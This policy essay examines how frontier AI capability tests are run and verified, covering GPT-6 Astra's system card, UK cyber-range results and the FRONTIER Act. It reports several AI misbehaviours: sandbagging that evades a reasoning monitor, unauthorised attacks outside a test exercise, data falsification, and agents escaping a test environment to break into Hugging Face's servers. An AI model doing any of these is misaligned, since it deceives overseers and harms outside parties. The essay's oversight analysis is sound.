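Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra before release. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though it could have used that finding to argue for a lower rating. This counts in favour of developer-led testing, because OpenAI's own experts found a danger that Irregular had missed.

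### Testing for AI self-improvement

For the third risk, self-improvement, OpenAI used five tests of research and engineering skill. In one, Astra had to find bugs in the company's past experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It solved 32 of 41, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for High. OpenAI reports no outside tests in the self-improvement chapter, and outsiders can't repeat the bug test because it relies on the company's internal code. An outside check would be most valuable here, because a developer has more to gain from a rating that is too low than from one that is too high.

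### The decision to release

A Critical rating doesn't prevent a release. During development, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the required safeguards. For the public launch, OpenAI's staff wrote a Safeguards Report, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. According to OpenAI's description at the launch, Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying customers.

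The first safeguard is the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight such prompts would still have about an even chance of getting at least one past Astra, since 0.915^8 is 0.49. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, including programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Four private companies tried to break the combined system, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

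### What an outsider can reconstruct

A careful reader of the card can learn which risks OpenAI tested for, how it chose many of its thresholds, roughly how hard it tried to elicit the abilities, and who else took part. That is a lot for a company document. The card also includes embarrassing details, and a change log lists OpenAI's revisions after publication.

OpenAI doesn't date the individual capability tests, but the test on recent browser flaws includes some from August, so it must have finished no more than about a month before the release. OpenAI also withholds the full Safeguards Report, the names of the software Astra broke and many of the test questions. It has good reasons for some of this, since naming the browser before its maker has fixed the flaws would help attackers, and publishing the questions would let future models learn the answers.

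Without transcripts of the tests, an outsider also can't explain odd results. On an older test of protein binding, Astra scored 0.0%, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. The helpful-only version of Astra also scored 0.0%, so refusals are an unlikely cause. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out a hidden fact about the answers from the name of a software setting. That is part of why OpenAI is retiring the test, but it doesn't explain Astra's score.

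A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that its real scores understate its abilities, but OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

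At least one of the card's numbers has an independent check. SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the virology questions, ran what appears to be the same test on a pre-release version of Astra. It excluded refused questions and got 57.8%, close to the roughly 60% that OpenAI's figures give when calculated the same way.

### The UK institute's hardest network

The UK's AI Security Institute published a much larger outside test on 1 December 2026. It tests whether a model can hack into cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which represented a small, weakly defended company. The institute then consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and built harder ranges.

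The hardest test, Zero Energy, simulates a corporate network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had no human help, and the institute tested them with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Completed runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 |
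| GPT-5.6 Sol | All attempts | 0 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so money would deter few attackers.

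Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network. More runs would narrow that range but provide little evidence about other networks.

A set-up error in the test also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it had the same extra access, the error probably didn't make the network easy. But the error might have let the stronger models skip a difficult first step.

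Nobody was defending the network either. In July the AI Security Institute had acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding defenders to such tests, partly because models may soon beat every undefended range. A security team that noticed an attack after an hour might stop a model that needs five hours to break in.

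The institute believes the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That seems right, but the support is partial because Zero Energy bears on the second route to Critical, planning and carrying out an attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. OpenAI's browser and kernel tests bear mainly on the first route. The two kinds of evidence are different enough that a mistake in one would be unlikely to affect the other.

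The result came out three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, so it could not have influenced the release unless the institute had shared earlier findings privately. It did affect advice to other organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre told them to reassess their resilience now.

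### What access outside testers get

The institute also needed OpenAI's cooperation, because only the developer can supply a version of the model with its safeguards off. Each outside tester described in Astra's system card had a different arrangement.

| Tester | What it tested | Access | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological abilities and safeguards | Pre-release and helpful-only versions | Couldn't tell whether Astra's best answer on evading DNA screening would work in practice |
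| Irregular | Hacking | Isolated test systems without public internet access | Solved none of the seven hardest challenges, so the test can't show how close Astra came |
| AI Security Institute | Unauthorised actions, and how easily people can monitor the model | Included the model's raw reasoning | Ran out of time for some tests |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two | Too little time to draw firm conclusions |
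| Four private companies | Jailbreaks | Feedback on which safeguard blocked an attempt | Tested only for jailbreaks |

Short tests can still reveal problems. The AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a fully simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI published these findings in its system card.

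But limited access makes reassuring results hard to interpret. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, across Apollo's tests at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test 41% and 51% of the time. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

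In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

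### Voluntary federal reviews

On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave federal testing a more formal structure with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer that takes part works with the government to determine whether its model qualifies and, if so, gives the government early access.

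The government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra. The government can also use secret knowledge of real attacks, which private testers lack. The disadvantage is that the threshold is classified, so the public can't tell whether the government has set it sensibly.

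Under this order, a developer can decline a review and still release its model, whereas a meat plant can't turn inspectors away and keep selling across state lines. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release, Tech Policy Press reports, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". Some newer laws do put duties on AI developers.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

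Outside testers also depend on the developer's staff, who can explain what a log means or which experiment is worth repeating. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely those employees can talk.

In July, OpenAI revealed an accident during testing in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

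On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They addressed the letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group, which had made the recommendation on Astra's safeguards.

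According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

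OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It called their conduct a breach of trust but did not say what they had shared.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A developer needs rules on confidential information, especially when its tests uncover flaws in other companies' software, and an employee could break those rules with good intentions. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed someone over contact with an evaluator it had brought in, without telling him what he had done wrong. Other employees would then have reason to say as little as possible to METR, even about things they were allowed to share. A worker who shows a federal inspector a meat plant's temperature log faces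 less uncertainty, because the regulations give the inspector a right to see it.

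## Laws and bills that have others check the developer's work

Outside evaluators of AI models in the United States mostly get only the access developers choose to give them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would give evaluators a legal right to more access. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves testing with developers and adds outside scrutiny as they grow. A new Under Secretary for AI Security at the Commerce Department would run the system. The bill sorts developers into three groups, partly by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in this table.

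| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

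The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a future model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could be dangerous, and Commerce could not cover it without a new law.

### Following the plan, and whether the plan would work

Under the FRONTIER Act, some outsiders check whether a developer follows its plan, and others check whether the plan would work. HACCP also separates these two questions.

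A large developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous. Each year an auditor reviews the developer's unredacted records and can speak to its staff. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework can pass every year.

Very large developers also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. To get a licence, an IVO must submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, so it could run its own tests. The developer must give the IVO timely access to records, systems and personnel, and the IVO must disclose any material limits on that access in its report. If this had been law in October, OpenAI's staff would have had a stronger basis for talking to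 an outside evaluator, at least if it was the company's IVO.

To be "adequate" under the bill, safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits but could contribute to a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the loss is $300 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

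### From a bad report to a corrective action

The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer therefore could not withhold an IVO's findings from the government the way Peanut Corporation of America withheld its positive *Salmonella* tests.

If the IVO recommends corrective actions, the following deadlines apply:

| Days after the developer receives the report | What has to happen |
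|---|---|
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do |
| 21 at the latest | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends Commerce a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report |

If an IVO learns something new between reports, such as an unexpected capability that invalidates its earlier conclusion, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The developer and the IVO then each have seven days to respond, and Commerce gets the result within 21 days after the developer receives the report.

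These deadlines are short, but they apply only to paperwork. A developer that misses one faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. No clause fines a developer whose answer the IVO finds inadequate, and section 5 doesn't expressly require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. Commerce might fix this, because the bill requires it to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Without such rules, an IVO could report the same weakness every six months, much as inspectors at Jarratt kept recording residue.

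The size of the fine relative to revenue also matters. A company just over the $5 billion revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day, so $1 million would be roughly a fifth of its daily revenue. For a company that takes in $50 billion a year, it would be 0.7%.

A developer also doesn't have to wait for the IVO before releasing a model. It must publish its own risk assessments by the time of release, but the IVO reports on a separate schedule. OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months this autumn, so a six-monthly report could come after two releases.

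The Under Secretary may order a new assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check on corrective actions or follow up a serious incident. This may be the bill's best safeguard against a lenient IVO, but the bill sets no minimum number of repeats and doesn't require a different IVO to do them. Commerce can demand the materials behind a report, though the bill doesn't expressly authorize it to test a model itself.

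### Who chooses and pays the verifier

The developer chooses its IVO from those with a licence. The bill doesn't specify who pays the IVO, but it creates no public fund or levy for this, so the developer presumably would. The bill explicitly allows the developer to pay the yearly auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result and neither company has a financial interest in the other.

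Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their auditors, and false reports were common until researchers changed the arrangement. The incentive could be stronger in AI because there are so few customers. If an IVO has two clients, losing one could halve its income. The bill requires an IVO to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, which will be hard to reconcile with being paid by that industry. Commerce would have to write the rules on conflicts of interest within 180 days, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs are independent.

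The threat of losing its licence, however, gives an IVO a reason to document problems. Commerce must revoke the licence if it finds that models the IVO verified lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. Most food auditors in the outbreak cases had no comparable reason to document problems. An IVO might recommend every precaution it can think of, but recommending too much is probably a better error to encourage than recommending too little.

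Victims of a disaster would have little recourse against an IVO. The bill makes it immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries from wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the immunity leaves Commerce as almost the only body that can punish a careless IVO, and Commerce must first detect the carelessness. The public would struggle to help detect it, because the bill exempts the assessment reports Commerce holds from freedom-of-information requests.

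King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, defends IVOs in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, arguing that their methods can change with the technology, whereas technical standards in a statute would be hard to update. Fathom, which supports the bill, expects a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could lead verifiers to improve their methods or to be more lenient, depending on how strictly Commerce grants and revokes licences.

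### Reporting incidents

A frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to Commerce, counting from when it has good reason to believe one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it. The bill defines four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them
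- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July would probably count as a loss of control. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, called an escape that week from a developer's testing environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would only partly prevent such secrecy, because incident reports would go to Commerce confidentially and Congress would receive anonymised information about them once a year from 2028.

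A bad test result is not an incident under these definitions. But when a developer releases a model, it must publish the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment it conducted under its framework. Read literally, "each" includes failed tests as well as the retest that finally passed, so the published results could reveal the kind of pattern that Maple Leaf's managers overlooked. A developer could weaken the rule by not counting early tests as assessments.

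Other incident-reporting rules set different deadlines. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described when the law was still a bill, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. Short deadlines help officials contain an incident, but early reports will often be incomplete, so the FRONTIER Act lets developers amend them.

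### Emergency orders

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could, in one of several specified ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An IVO that finds such a risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. An order can cover development, internal use and release, and it also covers modified versions of the model unless it exempts them.

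The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too immediate. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding each time.

The timetable could leave the Secretary only five days to issue a final order. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40 and the provisional order lapses on day 45. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect, and can't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. Five days is enough for a prepared agency, but a missed deadline could put a dangerous model back on sale.

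Courts can't review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. The developer can then challenge the final order in federal court in Washington, D.C. The order normally stays in force during the case, whereas Supreme Beef kept its inspectors while its lawsuit continued. Violating an order can cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison.

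These powers are strong, but they apply only to imminent danger. Under the bill, Commerce has no clear power to stop a model that lacks adequate safeguards but poses no imminent risk. FSIS, by contrast, can suspend a plant when recurring violations show that its HACCP system is inadequate.

Section 8 would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would also let a reluctant Secretary block federal action.

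### What would happen to state laws

The bill's last section, section 9, bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks. States keep their powers over child safety, consumer protection, civil rights and their own use of AI. State attorneys general could also choose to receive federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

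Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. The override in the July bill has no end date.

Its timing is a more immediate problem. Section 9 would take effect on enactment, since the bill gives no later date, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Commerce would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. During those 180 days, states could not enforce their own reporting rules, and the federal reporting system might not yet exist.

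The IVOs would start work even later. If Commerce took its full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licensed an IVO immediately afterwards, very large developers would have until about 18 months after enactment to hire one. The first report might not come until two years after enactment. Congress could avoid most of this gap by keeping state laws in force until each federal duty begins. A state might also argue that the word "new" protects existing duties, but the ban covers enforcing state rules as well as adopting them, which counts against that reading.

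### How the other measures divide the work

| Measure | Who tests | Who verifies | Who sees raw results | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Nobody has to; the developer discloses any use of outsiders | No outsider has a general right to them | No state official |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | No required auditor; a state office oversees disclosures | No outsider has a general right to them | No state official has an express power |
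| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer | Apparently an outside auditor | Probably only the auditor | No known state power |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer; the European Commission may also test | Outside evaluators in many cases, and the Commission's AI Office | The Commission, if it demands them | The Commission |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer and outside evaluators | Evaluators that register with Commerce | Presumably the evaluators | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
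| FRONTIER Act | Developer; the IVO may also test | Yearly auditor and licensed IVO | The auditor and the IVO; Commerce can demand the IVO's supporting materials | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent risks |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly make developers disclose their frameworks and report incidents. Disclosure lets outsiders catch a company that breaks a public promise, but they can't tell from a framework whether the company ran its tests properly.

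The European Commission has the broadest powers in the table. The AI Act lets it demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies may sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code adds outside evaluation, with some exceptions, and signatories normally send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing it in the EU. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the Commission's powers are useful only if it has staff who can interpret the evidence.

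### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, which is nearly the same measure the FRONTIER Act uses. But the draft gives Commerce much less power to respond than the Act does.

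Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

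Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, outside evaluators must register with the Commerce Department but need no licence. The developer may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result, and the evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Food audits give good grounds for this worry, but it also applies to the FRONTIER Act's yearly auditors, who need proven competence but no licence.

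Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. There is also a reasonable case for involving a court, since an official with a grudge could misuse a power to ban products. Anthropic may have its own experience in mind, because Hashim describes it as a past target of the executive branch. The FRONTIER Act addresses the risk of misuse with written findings, a hearing and later court review. This lets the government act before the dispute is settled, which is better in an emergency.

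The draft is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had proposed publicly. In June, the company wanted governments to be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That month it also asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, the Miami Herald reported.

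Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the draft put the company's framework into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic wanted in law, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the clause was too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum for the states.

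### Objections to the FRONTIER Act

*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that the bill provides for neither truly independent verification nor records made at the time of the work. The bill's text supports the second criticism. It requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but it doesn't require a developer to log each test as it runs, the way a meat plant logs each temperature. An IVO that arrives months later may have to rely on whatever the developer happened to save. This would be simple to fix, and Commerce might be able to do so through its minimum requirements for frameworks.

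A safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the July bill, concedes that it is "not perfect" and calls it a first step that can pass. That is a fair defence of a modest bill, but it is weaker when the bill overrides state laws indefinitely, because states could not add protections in the areas it overrides while Congress worked on the next step.

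Companies worry about cost and having to follow different rules in every state. The sponsors answer that the bill covers only a handful of developers and gives them one national standard. Companies also disagree with each other about state rules. Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill whose AI provisions OpenAI opposed, and OpenAI suggested a requirement like the one in Illinois instead (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*).

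If a federal law overrode state rules, states would mainly lose the freedom to experiment. A uniform rule saves developers money because they don't have to hire several auditors to answer the same question. But the first state laws appeared while Congress had passed nothing comparable, and any mistake in a single federal rule would apply nationwide. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, argues that a law overriding state rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve. The FRONTIER Act largely meets that test because Commerce can update its requirements for frameworks and IVOs. Anthropic's draft doesn't, since it would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators.

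### Where the measures stood in December 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act in committee in September, with no action since its introduction. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a bill that hasn't passed by then expires, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The Senate's own draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care could fill the FRONTIER Act's largest gap by making a developer answerable for inadequate safeguards before the danger is imminent. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported at the end of September that negotiations had stalled. In October a House Democrat proposed making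 it easier to sue developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In October, Hashim counted Illinois's SB 315 among existing state laws. EU duties for developers of the most capable models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

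Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, but that the White House may not be receptive.

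## How far a regulator can check a developer's test results

The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier read a developer's test records and question its staff. Whether that is enough depends on what the developer got wrong or left out. A regulator or a verifier acting for it can check a dangerous-capability evaluation in four ways, each of which catches a different false claim. The table shows roughly what each check requires.

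| Check | Access | Staff | Computing | A false claim it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the records | Test plans, complete logs and transcripts | A small team for some weeks | Almost none | "The model passed", when it passed only on the fifth retest |
| Re-running the developer's test | The same model version, questions and tools | Engineers who can rebuild the set-up | Up to as much as the original test | "The model scored 10%", when it normally scores 20% |
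| Running secret tests | A version that doesn't refuse, and ideally some view of its inner workings | Experts in the threat as well as in AI | Often more than the original test | "The model can't do this", when it fails only on familiar questions |
| Examining whether the tests fit the threat | The developer's reasons for its tasks and thresholds | Senior experts in biology, security and AI | Almost none | "A low score means the model is safe", when the tasks miss the real danger |

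### Reading the records

Developers can disclose very different amounts about their own tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer may offer only a statement. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which gave METR nothing to check. A more open developer would share full reports and transcripts. Transcripts matter because they can show why a model scored low. It may have lacked the ability, refused to answer or lost its connection to a tool, and only a lack of ability is reassuring.

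Complete records also show how often the developer retested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous help on 10% of prompts and that the developer's adjustments do nothing. A retest with 20 prompts will still be clean, with no dangerous answers, 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). If the developer adjusts and retests five times, the chance of at least one clean result is 48%. Only if the developer has logged all five results can a regulator see them and ask for a much larger test.

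Even a regulator with very good access to a developer's records may not be able to settle what they mean. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them, but readers can't check the reasoning. A regulator with a right to see confidential records would avoid that problem, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it.

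Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. Evaluators working inside a company are more likely to notice that a record is missing, but the company still produces the records. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit lasting a few weeks relies largely on the company's unverified statements and can't detect deliberate concealment. To rule out deception, they would want continuous monitoring and logs that reveal any tampering. They thought this might become feasible in late 2027 if investment began soon.

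### Re-running the developer's test

A regulator can check a score by re-running a random sample of the test's tasks. Suppose a developer reports that its model completes 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but the true rate is 20%. The regulator re-runs 50 tasks and challenges the report if the model completes 10 or more. It would wrongly challenge an honest report of 10% about 2% of the time, but would catch the false report only 56% of the time. With 200 tasks and a cut-off of 29, it would wrongly challenge about 3% of honest reports and catch the false one 98% of the time. As with *Salmonella* sampling, reducing both errors takes a larger sample, which here quadruples the computing bill.

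The re-run also has to use the same model, instructions, tools and time limits, or a different score won't show that the developer's result was wrong. Brundage and colleagues include re-runs in a deeper audit that takes months and can catch a company that reports only its most favourable results. The auditors would also check that the model they tested is the one customers get.

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators have often had much less. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. The drawback of a longer period is that the developer may change the model substantially before release.

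Developers don't always plan for outsiders to repeat their tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 10% on third-party replication because its framework mentioned outside evaluators but not anyone repeating the company's own evaluations.

Re-running the developer's tests also repeats any mistakes in them. If the model scored low because the testers gave it poor instructions, a regulator who reuses those instructions will get the same low score and appear to confirm it.

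### Running secret tests

Secret questions help because a developer can prepare a model for questions the developer already knows. It could train the model to fail or refuse every question in a familiar biology test while leaving the underlying knowledge intact, so the model would still do well on new questions. Prior exposure can also inflate a score, as it may have done for GPT-6 Astra on the older browser flaws. A regulator would have reason to suspect one of these problems if the model's scores differed greatly between familiar and secret questions of similar difficulty.

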